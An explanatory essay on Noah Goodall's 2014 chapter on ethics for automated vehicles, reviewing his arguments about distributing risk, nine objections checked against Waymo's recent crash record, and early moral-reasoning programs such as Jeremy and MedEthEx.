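# Noah Goodall's "Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles" (2014)

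## The chapter and its companion paper

Noah Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) is a ten-page book chapter about the ethics of programming cars that drive themselves. An automated vehicle is one whose computer steers, brakes and accelerates, whether or not a person sits ready to take over. Goodall argues that such a vehicle spreads risk among the people on and around the road whenever it moves, and that how it does so is an ethical matter even when its hardware and sensors work perfectly. Little had been published on the subject at the time, although Google had announced a fleet of seven test cars in 2010 and several large carmakers had followed with research programmes. In the chapter's companion paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Goodall knew of no published research on how a highly automated vehicle ought to crash.

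The chapter is on pages 93 to 102 of Gereon Meyer and Sven Beiker's *Road Vehicle Automation* (2014), a 22-chapter volume in Springer's series Lecture Notes in Mobility. The book grew out of an expert workshop held at Stanford University in July 2013 by the Transportation Research Board, part of the US National Academies. Springer released the e-book on 7 June 2014 and the hardcover on 25 June. The book is mainly for academic researchers, but Goodall also wrote for beginners, calling his chapter "a guide for those first encountering ethical systems" in the context of automated vehicles. By 2024 the chapter had 79 citations and nearly 10,000 accesses, according to Springer's website. A free preprint matches the printed text except for small changes of wording, and quotations from the chapter follow the preprint.

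Goodall came to the subject as a civil engineer. The Virginia Transportation Research Council's staff page, *Noah J. Goodall, Ph.D., P.E.*, lists three civil engineering degrees from the University of Virginia, a state engineering licence and his present post as senior research scientist. He wrote the chapter while working at the same state research centre in Charlottesville, then called the Virginia Center for Transportation Innovation and Research. His other reports there cover topics such as freeway congestion, collision warnings for transit buses and emergencies involving electric vehicles. His training shows in the chapter. He takes much of his evidence from highway design standards and crash statistics, and he asks, among other things, whether anyone could program a given moral theory.

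### Why driving distributes risk

Goodall asks how an automated vehicle should behave when a driving decision is ethically difficult, above all in the moments before a crash. He begins by separating this from the question of liability, or who is at fault when a vehicle crashes while driving itself, which he leaves to others.

The argument starts from stopping times. At 100 km/h a passenger car needs three seconds to stop completely, and a loaded tractor trailer needs eight. If the braking is steady, the car covers about 42 metres in that time and the truck about 111. The car's figure is, if anything, generous, since stopping in three seconds takes nearly all the grip that ordinary tyres have on a dry road. To travel in complete safety, the vehicle would have to predict accurately what everything around it will do until it has stopped, which Goodall calls "simply not possible given the close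 proximities of road vehicles". Some risk would remain at any useful speed even with better sensors, because they measure where a neighbouring car is now and cannot measure where its driver will steer two seconds later.

Goodall concludes that the car, or its programmer beforehand, has to settle what level of danger is tolerable, both to the car and to its neighbours on the road. If the risk is acceptable, the next decision is "how to apportion this risk among affected parties".

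One of Goodall's examples is a car that crosses the centreline to pass a cyclist. This gives the cyclist more room than staying in the lane would, but it raises the risk of a head-on collision for the car's passengers and anyone coming the other way. Almost every such pass ends without injury, whichever line the car takes, but the car's software has still shifted risk from one person to another.

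In another example, a runaway truck closes in from behind, and the automated vehicle can escape only by side-swiping the car in the next lane. The transfer is plainer here, because the occupants avoid a possibly very bad crash by causing a lesser one for people the truck was not threatening. Goodall's companion paper has a harsher variant, in which the vehicle is stopped at a traffic signal with queued cars on every side as a distracted truck driver approaches. The vehicle cannot avoid a collision, and its software can only try to make it less severe.

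Goodall's case for treating this as an ethical problem rests largely on a premise he states a few pages later, while answering one of his nine objections: "Any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics". Even a policy of minimizing total risk, which an engineer might think leaves no moral question, is one answer to who should bear the risk. It allows a large risk to the cyclist whenever that gives the lowest total, while a policy of protecting cyclists first would sometimes choose a different path. I think the premise is sound for cases like these, where making one person safer puts another in more danger. It is less relevant where one path is safest for everyone, as is presumably true in much of ordinary driving.

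Goodall does not estimate how often the two kinds of case arise, and in the companion paper he lists their frequency among topics for further research. He is also slightly more cautious about this in the printed chapter than in the preprint. In the preprint he wrote, "Ethical decisions are needed whenever there is risk", but in the printed chapter he says only that morally ambiguous situations *can* occur whenever there is risk. The weaker claim is easier to defend and is enough for his aim of showing that the subject deserves research.

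In the companion paper, Goodall points out that a human driver can choose how to crash on the spot, whereas an automated vehicle acts on logic that somebody "developed and coded months or years ago". The argument does not require the machine to have moral views of its own, because people make the moral choice in advance and in general terms, and the computer applies it when no person has time to step in.

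Recent engineering work supports the middle step of the argument, the claim that risk to the vehicle can differ from risk to other road users. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) deals with motion planning, the part of the software that picks a path and a speed. The researchers write that recent planners minimise risk only from the automated vehicle's own perspective. They built a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user, and found that the risk generally differs from that perspective. If the risks were always the same, a vehicle that minimised its own risk would also minimise everyone else's, and there would be little need to decide how to apportion risk.

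### Terms and the scale of automation

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that behave morally in situations they have not met before and for which nobody wrote an instruction. A car that stops at a red light is not an example, because it is following an instruction written for red lights.

Most of the chapter's moral theory concerns two approaches. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it follows rules or duties, which for a machine means limits it may not cross. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best total outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. It is the main form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and Goodall prefers that broader term in the companion paper. In the cyclist example, a deontological program might contain a minimum passing distance that the car must never break. A utilitarian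 program would instead weigh the possible injuries to everyone by their probabilities and take the path with the smallest sum.

The trolley problem, a thought experiment that dates to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot, sets ethical theories against each other. Someone must choose whether to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In a well-known variant, the only way to save the five is to push a person onto the track. People respond differently to the two cases, even though the number of deaths is the same. Goodall uses the problem cautiously because it assumes that the outcome of each choice is certain, while a car's software can never predict outcomes with certainty.

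For degrees of automation, Goodall relies on a scale that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued in May 2013. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* (2013) defines five levels:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings.
- Level 1: the car automates one or more functions, such as cruise control or automatic braking, and each works independently of the others.
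- Level 2: at least two functions work together, for example adaptive cruise control with lane centring, so that the driver can have hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at once. The driver must still watch the road, and the system can hand back control without warning.
- Level 3: the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver need not watch constantly, but must be available to take over after a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". NHTSA put no number of seconds on this.
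- Level 4: the car drives the entire trip. Nobody has to be available to take control, or even be on board.

Level 4 vehicles were still hypothetical in 2013. NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without someone in the driver's seat ready to take control, and Goodall notes in the companion paper that no Level 4 vehicle yet existed.

The level numbers have since changed meaning. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA replaced its own scale with that of SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from 0 to 5. The same policy listed "Ethical Considerations" among fifteen areas that manufacturers should cover in a voluntary safety letter. At SAE level 4, the car needs no human to take over but can operate only in certain places and conditions; at level 5, it can drive wherever and whenever a human could. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions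 for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is a later edition of this scale. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation …*, uses the SAE scale to put Waymo's driverless taxis at level 4. Those taxis seem to meet the 2013 definition of level 4 too, since their passengers have no part in the driving.

### Two texts from the same year

The companion paper appeared in *Transportation Research Record*, the journal of the Transportation Research Board, and its main ideas are older than the book. Goodall presented a poster at the 2013 workshop, *Ethical Decision Making in Automated Vehicles During Unavoidable Crashes*, whose abstract is nearly word for word that of the paper and already contains the three-phase proposal. According to the Virginia Transportation Research Council, he won a Best Poster award there. The paper was therefore well advanced when the book was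 being put together, which may be why the chapter spends so much of its length on the more basic question of whether anyone needs to study the ethics of automated vehicles.

| | Chapter | Companion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Place of publication | *Road Vehicle Automation*, pp. 93–102 | *Transportation Research Record* 2424, pp. 58–65 |
| Main subject | Risk in all driving, including crashes | Unavoidable crashes |
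| Perfect cars will still crash | Yes | Yes |
| Drivers may fail to take over in time | Yes | Yes |
| Rules and utilitarianism each fall short | Yes | Yes |
| Nine objections with replies | Yes | No |
| Review of ethics programs | Yes | No |
| Worked crash scenario and formula | No | Yes |
| Section on learning from human judgments | No | Yes |
| Three-phase proposal | No | Yes |
| Demand that a vehicle explain its decisions | No | Yes |

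The shared claims rest on much the same evidence. In both texts, Goodall uses robotics research to show that perfect sensing cannot rule out a collision with something unpredictable, and the same test-track study to show that drivers' attention wanders once the car is steering. His criticisms of the two moral theories also overlap, including the example of a vehicle that would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet to avoid hitting one without.

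In the companion paper, Goodall asks whether decisions need a moral component "during unavoidable crashes", and works through an example in which a bus veers into the path of an automated vehicle on a bridge. One could object that such crashes are too rare to matter. Because of the difference in subject, that objection is weaker against the chapter, which treats even passing a cyclist as an ethical decision.

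In the chapter, Goodall cites the paper, then still under submission, for his fuller criticism of rules and utilitarianism and for his figures on how far an automated vehicle must drive to show that it is safer than a human driver. In the paper, he cites the chapter once, for the objection that better sensors and algorithms will eventually end crashes.

Goodall requires an automated vehicle to explain its decisions in natural language only in the companion paper, as the last of the three phases. The closest he comes to this in the chapter is a remark that the Metric of Evil, a US Army-funded program that compares the morality of two battlefield actions, gives the user a verdict without the evidence for it. He notes this as a limitation of that program but does not make explanation a requirement for cars.

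## Nine objections to research on car ethics, and Goodall's replies

Goodall spends roughly half of the chapter on nine objections he expected, and answers four of them in a single paragraph each. In 2014 he had to argue mainly from robotics theory and the crash statistics of human drivers. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has since put thousands of cars on the road with nobody in the driver's seat, so most of his replies can now be checked against their record.

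### Cars that never crash or are never at fault

The most basic objection is that automated vehicles will never crash, or will crash so rarely that nobody needs to plan for it. Goodall answers that vehicles with imperfect systems will crash because of hardware failures, software bugs, and errors in perception and reasoning. Even a car that correctly identifies a pedestrian may wrongly predict whether she is about to step off the kerb.

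Perfect cars that share the road with human drivers face what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, a position and motion from which every possible manoeuvre ends in a crash. A car is in such a state if, for example, an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead when it needs 42 to stop, with a lorry on one side and a wall on the other. A robot among predictable objects can check in advance that its path never enters one, but a car's safety depends on what other people will do next. It can only model what they are likely to do and keep the probability low, and Google was then trying to patent a method of this kind. A car that tried to rule out every possible crash would itself be a hazard, because it would have to dodge manoeuvres like the "flying pass" many times a day. In a flying pass, a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and moves into a turn lane at the last moment, which looks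 exactly like the start of a rear-end crash.

Even if every car were automated and drove perfectly, there would still be animals, pedestrians and cyclists on the road. Goodall cites 256,000 US crashes involving wildlife in 2000, 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists. Those cars had human drivers, and automated cars would presumably avoid many such crashes because they don't get distracted. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how many crashes would remain, but Goodall claims only that some would.

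That claim has held up. One recent crash closely resembles the companion paper's example of a car hit from behind at a traffic signal. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA. In June 2026, a driverless Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when an SUV approached at high speed, crossed two lanes and hit its rear corner. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

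The Scottsdale crash is also relevant to the objection that automated vehicles will never, or rarely, be responsible for a crash. Goodall briefly replies that being free from liability is not the same as behaving ethically, and that a car should protect the people at fault as well as its own occupants. In Scottsdale, the person who was badly hurt seems to have caused the crash.

The objection's factual prediction was quite accurate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), covering a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reported that Waymo's cars rarely started the collisions they were in. But a car can be dangerous without being legally at fault. Goodall gave an example in August 2026, when he presented safety data to a Virginia state working group. A retired crash investigator objected that the cause of a crash is rarely in question, and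 that he knew of no investigation that partly blamed a car for braking hard before someone hit it from behind. According to the Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *Minutes* (2026), Goodall replied that a car might brake violently for a shadow it mistakes for an object, and that this needless braking would be dangerous even if the driver behind were legally at fault. This is a stronger answer than the one in the chapter, because it shows how a company could tune its cars to avoid blame while still endangering the traffic behind them.

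The objection that automated vehicles will meet only each other is the weakest of the nine. Goodall cites an estimate that replacing 90% of US vehicles would take 30 years even if every new one were fully automated. That period has not begun, because most new vehicles are still not fully automated. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported on a Waymo recall of fewer than 4,000 cars, in a country with hundreds of millions of vehicles.

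### Rare dilemmas and human drivers

Another objection is that crashes requiring a difficult ethical choice are extremely unlikely, and that philosophers make them seem common by inventing trolley problems. Goodall replies by quoting Burkhard Bilger's 2013 *New Yorker* profile of Google's team: "What if a cat runs into the road? A deer? A child?" He thinks uncertainty makes it hard to apply even a rule such as always avoiding the child, and avoiding the cat when it is safe to do so. The car may misidentify the object or wrongly predict what it will do next and where swerving will lead. He therefore regards the trolley problem as the simpler case.

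Waymo's cars have now encountered both a cat and a child. In October 2025, one of them killed KitKat, a liquor-store cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. Waymo told Mission Local (2025) that the cat darted under the car as the car pulled away from a stop. If that is right, there was probably no dilemma, because staying put would have endangered nobody. The car only needed to detect the cat.

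The child is a better test. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph in the opposite direction, braked, but its front right corner struck her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

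The car's speed before the girl appeared is what mattered. Nothing in the account suggests that the car had to choose between two people, and it had no passengers to protect. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6, which took off 17² − 6² = 253. A car starting at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose, so it would have stopped before reaching her if it had braked equally hard from the same spot. This is a rough estimate, and the investigators have not yet settled the cause. The speed limit rose from 15 mph to 25 about 40 feet before the crash site. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

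So the objection may well be right about dramatic dilemmas. But whether this child was hit probably depended on an ordinary choice about how much to slow down for children who might be behind a line of cars.

Goodall takes much the same view in the abstract of a 2025 keynote, published in 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *Ethics and Autonomous Vehicles Workshop*. He writes that engineers often dismiss ethics as an impractical philosophical exercise, particularly when confronted with a trolley problem, and recalls that communication often failed in the field's early years. He would now begin with lane position and following distance, and describe them in terms of risk management, an approach he had adopted by 2016. He still thinks the subject matters because, "in the absence of legislation", the engineers are the ones who put moral decisions into the software.

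Some critics would leave those decisions to the human driver, who is supposed to be available to take over in a level 2 or 3 vehicle on NHTSA's 2013 scale. Goodall doubts that people can do this. In a test-track study he cites, a quarter of the drivers read while the car drove itself, even with a researcher present. NHTSA did not specify how much warning a level 3 driver should get, so Goodall uses highway design standards, which recommend giving drivers 200 to 400 metres to perceive and react to an unusual situation at 100 km/h. A car covers that distance in 7 to 14 seconds, and the long-range radar of the time could see about 9 seconds ahead at that speed. The car might therefore detect a hazard too late to give its driver a full warning.

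This comparison is less damning than it looks. In the companion paper, Goodall adds that the design distances are for complex situations, such as approaching a toll plaza, and are at the upper end of what drivers need. He also says that an oncoming object could require up to 800 metres. Either way, a crash can develop in much less than seven seconds, which is enough for his argument.

The objection no longer applies to robotaxis, because they have no driver who could take over. After the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The NTSB describes such remote assistance as information or advice, and the car received none before the impact. The objection still matters for partly automated cars that their owners are supposed to supervise.

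A related objection is that human drivers rarely make ethical decisions, so nobody should expect cars to make them. Goodall answers that drivers often make them without noticing, such as when they speed or cross a yellow line to give a cyclist room. Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, so he expects new situations to keep arising.

He could have added that a driver who speeds does so in one car, while a company's speed setting governs a whole fleet. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supported this with three links to video footage, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the allegation is true, one setting or bug could be putting children near many schools at extra risk.

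### Following the law or minimising damage

Many engineers would rather program a car to obey the law and leave the ethics to legislators. Goodall borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. A sensible driver checks for oncoming traffic and goes around, but a car that strictly obeys the law has to wait until somebody clears the branch. Legislators could write an exception, but they would then have to define words like "obstruction" and "safe" for a computer that is never completely certain of what it perceives. Goodall concedes that sufficiently complete and precise laws would solve the problem, but he thinks existing law is nowhere near that standard.

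In the United States this is still largely true. When Goodall wrote the companion paper, he found that no U.S. automated-vehicle law dealt with how a computer should behave before a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA proposed new safety guidance, which would be voluntary. The slides in the Autonomous Driving Workgroup's *Agenda* (2026) list the guidance's 15 planned chapters, which cover matters such as work zones, crashworthiness and behaviour after a crash. None is about how a vehicle should choose what to do in an unavoidable crash.

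Germany has gone further. Its government's ethics commission issued 20 principles in 2017. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) mention two that concern crashes: human life comes before property, and the software must not select people by their personal attributes. Since 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required both of autonomous vehicles. A car there must hit a fence rather than a person, and it may not be programmed to spare a young pedestrian over an old one. But these rules do not settle whether to accept a small risk to two people or a larger risk to one, which is closer to the decisions Goodall has in mind.

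Even a clear rule can be hard to program. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo was recalling its software after Texas officials documented at least 19 illegal passes of stopped buses in one school year. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into the recall, covering 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said its fix was fully in place, although Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. Stopping for a school bus poses no moral puzzle, so these cases support only the practical half of Goodall's reply. The Santa Monica crash supports the other half, since 17 mph was well under the posted limit and it was still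 unclear how cautious the car should have been.

The eighth objection is that a car should simply minimise damage at all times. Goodall replies that this is itself an ethical theory, utilitarianism, and that it is unfair because it would steer the car towards whichever vehicle had the better safety rating.

### The cost of delay

One objection is that the overall benefits of automation outweigh any risk from an unethical vehicle. If automated cars will save lives, then anything that delays them, including research into their ethics, leads to more deaths. Goodall calls this "perhaps the strongest argument" against such research. The argument is still current. After IIHS published its 2026 study, the head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be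 flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

One of Goodall's replies was that nobody had yet shown the safety benefit. In the companion paper, Goodall uses a calculation from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith to find how many crash-free miles a car would need to show it. Suppose human drivers travel M miles per crash on average and crashes occur independently at a steady rate. A car exactly as safe as the average human then has a probability of e^(−m/M) of driving m miles without a crash. For 99% confidence that the car is safer, this probability must fall below 1%, so m must exceed M × ln(100), or about 4.6 × M.

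In 2009 Americans drove 2,954 billion miles, and about 18.7 million vehicles were in crashes, or one vehicle per 158,000 miles. Multiplying by 4.6 gives the roughly 725,000 miles the car would need to drive without a crash. Fatal crashes involved one vehicle per 65 million miles, so the car would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. By April 2013 Google's cars had driven about 435,000 miles, with test drivers ready to intervene.

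The test works only for a car that has never crashed, and even a car twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a one in ten chance of passing. Any large fleet will eventually have crashes, however safe its cars are, so researchers have to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, did this for Waymo's driverless cars in four cities up to the end of 2024. Companies report many minor bumps that a human driver would never take to the police, so the researchers kept only crashes that a typical driver would probably have reported. Overall they found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, as Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reported, which is 68% fewer. Goodall's slides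 for the Autonomous Driving Workgroup give the results by city:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Police-reported crashes per million miles: Waymo | Police-reported crashes per million miles: humans | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.1 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
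| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had about 31 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 131. That gap is far too large to be due to luck. The Austin figure is based on about two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate.

The IIHS study found an even larger gap in injury crashes: Waymo had 81% fewer per mile than human drivers, Carrier Management (2026) reported. But injury rates can make a robotaxi's driving look safer than it is. Goodall told the Autonomous Driving Workgroup that these cars often drive empty and that newer cars protect their occupants better. Deaths are also still too rare to compare. At the 2009 national rate, human drivers would have had less than one fatal crash in the roughly 50 million miles the study covers, so even a record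 of no fatal crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

Goodall said in August 2026 that it is "not definitively known" whether automated driving systems are safer than comparable humans. Teoh sounded more confident when he told Claims Journal (2026) that it was fair to say the cars had lower crash rates in the areas where they operate. They differ mostly in scope, because Goodall was speaking of the whole industry and all conditions. He also thinks that a good system in the right circumstances is "probably significantly safer". According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, and NHTSA declined in May 2026 to collect it. Without mileage, outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other operators.

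Goodall also wants a tougher benchmark than the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. His slides cite a study in which sober, attentive and cautious drivers crashed 33% less than average, and a survey in which people preferred automated cars to crash 80% less. Waymo's 68% reduction is well above the first figure but below the second. For Waymo, in the places where it operates, the reply that the benefits are speculative no longer holds, and the argument from delay is stronger than it was in 2014.

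The chapter has two other replies, and neither depends on the benefits being uncertain. One, which Goodall again takes from Lin, is that a fall in total deaths might still be unacceptable if it shifted risk from one group to another, for example if fewer people died in cars but more cyclists did. In a 2025 paper from Waymo, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues broke down the crashes in the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles by type. Goodall told the Autonomous Driving Workgroup that their range for crashes with cyclists was 41% to 97% fewer than for human drivers. Cyclists therefore seem to have benefited too. For some rarer types, there are too few data to tell whether crashes fell. Collisions with another vehicle while backing could be anywhere from 100% less frequent to 87% more frequent. The cyclist result also covers only one company and counts collisions of all kinds, while Lin's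 worry was about deaths.

The other reply is that people do not judge risks by the number of deaths alone, so cars must behave acceptably if the public is to trust them. For example, KQED (2025) reported that within days of a Waymo car killing KitKat, a cat, San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder was calling on state lawmakers to let counties decide whether automated vehicles could operate on their roads. This happened even though Waymo's cars were crashing less often than human drivers in the city. A company that wants to avoid delay therefore has its own reasons to care about how its cars treat people and animals.

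Goodall never challenges the premise that research into ethics slows deployment, though there is little sign that it has. Waymo has put nearly 4,000 driverless cars on the road although the questions in his chapter are still open, and its recalls and federal investigations were about school buses, construction zones and a child in the road.

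## Moral theories and the programs built on them

In the last part of the chapter, Goodall considers which moral theory a car could use and whether anyone had implemented one on a computer. The two tasks he sets are to state what society values across a wide range of situations and to express those values in terms usable by a computer, which lacks a person's ability to recognize what matters or reason by analogy. Stating the values is hard partly because most research on moral judgment uses single choices with known outcomes, as in the trolley problem, while a car faces a series of choices with uncertain outcomes.

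### Rules, costs and dose limits

Rules can fail when a program applies them literally, even though they look easier to program. Goodall tests the best-known rules for robots, the three laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, the first of which prohibits harming humans. A car about to hit something should brake hard, but hard braking can give the passengers whiplash before the collision, so a program that followed the first law literally might not brake at all. A human driver knows without thinking that a slower crash is worth the risk of whiplash.

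The example is a little unfair to Asimov, whose first law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. But including that clause barely helps, because braking and not braking would then both violate the law if a program applied it literally. The natural fix is to allow a small harm that prevents a larger one, but then the program has to compare harms and their probabilities, which a simple prohibition was supposed to make unnecessary. Goodall doubts that any set of rules could cover every situation. He adds that people have never completely agreed on right and wrong, so whoever writes the rules has no agreed set of principles to work from.

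A utilitarian program compares manoeuvres directly and picks the one with the lowest expected harm, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Goodall grants that this is easy to compute but thinks it is hard to decide what to count. If harm is measured by the cost of the damage, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is less likely to suffer a costly brain injury. If it must hit one of two cars, it will hit the one with the better safety rating.

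Counting injuries or deaths instead of money would be a better measure, but it would produce the same two results, because helmets and strong car bodies prevent injuries too. The method also acts on differences that are too small to matter. If the helmeted rider's risk is one percentage point lower, every car with the same software hits that rider, so the people who took precautions are always the ones hit. Goodall writes that most people would consider the safety-rating result unfair, though he cites no survey.

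A utilitarian has a partial answer. If riders learned that cars were programmed to hit helmeted riders over unhelmeted ones, some would stop wearing helmets, and a utilitarian would count the resulting injuries too. But the programmers would then have to estimate how their policy changes motorcyclists' habits, which is much harder than estimating the harm in one crash. And if the effect were small, the car would still hit the helmeted rider.

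Goodall expects that cars will need a mixture of moral theories, and he takes radiation protection as his model. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that radiation safety applies three requirements together. Justification means that an exposure must do enough good to be worth having. Optimisation means keeping the total exposure as low as is reasonable. Individual dose limits cap what any one person may receive, even where a higher dose for that person would lower the total. Hansson links these to virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express), utilitarianism and deontological ethics respectively. The three-part structure is useful even if these labels don't fit, and the link between justification and virtue does seem loose, since whether an activity does more good than harm is a question about results.

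When a car is behind a cyclist, its software might check whether passing is worth the risk, look for the path with the least expected harm, and reject any path that exposes the cyclist to more than a fixed level of risk. This cap would stop the car from putting more and more risk on one person to slightly reduce the total expected harm.

Goodall gives Hansson's mixture only two sentences and doesn't work out a version for cars. He also doesn't discuss how its limits would apply in a crash. A hospital can usually cancel a procedure that would give someone too high a dose, but a car in an inevitable collision state cannot avoid the crash, and every manoeuvre it has left may put somebody over the limit. So the model probably fits the ordinary driving decisions in the chapter better than it fits crashes.

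### Jeremy, W.D. and MedEthEx

Goodall reviews six programs built to help with moral decisions, none of them for cars. One of the earliest, Jeremy, applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. As Goodall describes it, the user estimates the intensity, duration and probability of each outcome. The program multiplies these estimates, then adds the products for everyone affected to give each action a score. He suggests that crash models could supply the estimates in a car.

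The runaway truck example can be worked through with invented numbers, with severity on a scale from 0 to 10 and duration in days. If the car stays in its lane, its passenger has a 50% chance of an injury of severity 8 that lasts 100 days, which gives 8 × 100 × 0.5 = 400. If the car side-swipes its neighbour, the passenger's score is 2 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 and the other driver's is 5 × 60 × 0.4 = 120, for a total of 130. Jeremy would therefore recommend the side-swipe. The sum leaves out the fact that the other driver was in no danger until the car moved over. A dose limit of 100 per person would not decide between the options, because both exceed it.

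The real program was cruder than this. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a version that does not ask about duration. The user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from 2 to −2, and one of three likelihoods, scored 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. This likelihood scale would be useless for driving, where most risks are tiny, because a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist would be scored 0.2, the same as a one-in-five chance.

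Finer scales would fix that problem, but Anderson and colleagues moved on because adding up pleasure can justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. Their next programs used duties instead. One of them, W.D., draws on the philosopher William D. Ross, who listed seven duties: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people justly, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. A stronger duty can override a weaker one, but Ross offered only intuition for deciding which is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues worried that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing.

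They had a program learn the priorities among duties from cases on which ethicists agree. An expert scores how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, then says which action is right. A user can then enter a new case and get a verdict. According to Goodall, W.D. and its medical successor MedEthEx both work this way and also report which duties mattered most.

MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four cases, plus the same four with the answers reversed as examples of what not to do. The numbers below are the right action's score on each duty minus the other action's score.

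| Patient's refusal | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Has incurable cancer, is convinced he is free of it, and refuses treatment that would give him a few more months | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
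| Refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program learned a principle from these. A health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would lead to any preventable harm or a severe loss of benefit. The worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal, whatever the harm.

No fixed set of weights could have produced this result. If h, b and a are the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + b), and the cancer case requires h + b > a. Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible unless respecting a patient's autonomy counts against an action. Anderson and colleagues had concluded that weights could not express how the duties relate, and used a method that learns logical rules instead. This matters for cars because a sum of weighted harms is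 the obvious thing for an engineer to program, and such a sum can fail to fit even four uncontroversial medical cases.

The principle also gave answers for the other 14 possible cases. This is a modest result, because there are only 18 cases in all: harm and benefit each have three levels, and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous. The correct answers fit in a short list: accept all nine fully autonomous refusals, accept two of the others, and try again in the remaining seven. These answers came from two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist.

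Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields, and because health workers would have the information to judge how strongly each duty applies. Neither advantage carries over to driving. Much of the moral thinking also takes place in scoring the duties. MedEthEx helps by asking the user questions about the case and turning the answers into scores, using knowledge the team took from ethicists, but it still needs a person who knows the patient's situation well enough to answer.

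Still, MedEthEx is closer to what Goodall wants than he suggests. He classes it as deontological, but Anderson and colleagues trace its duties of doing good and avoiding harm to utilitarianism. MedEthEx combines these duties with a near-absolute respect for autonomous choices, a mixture somewhat like Hansson's.

### Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and the Metric of Evil

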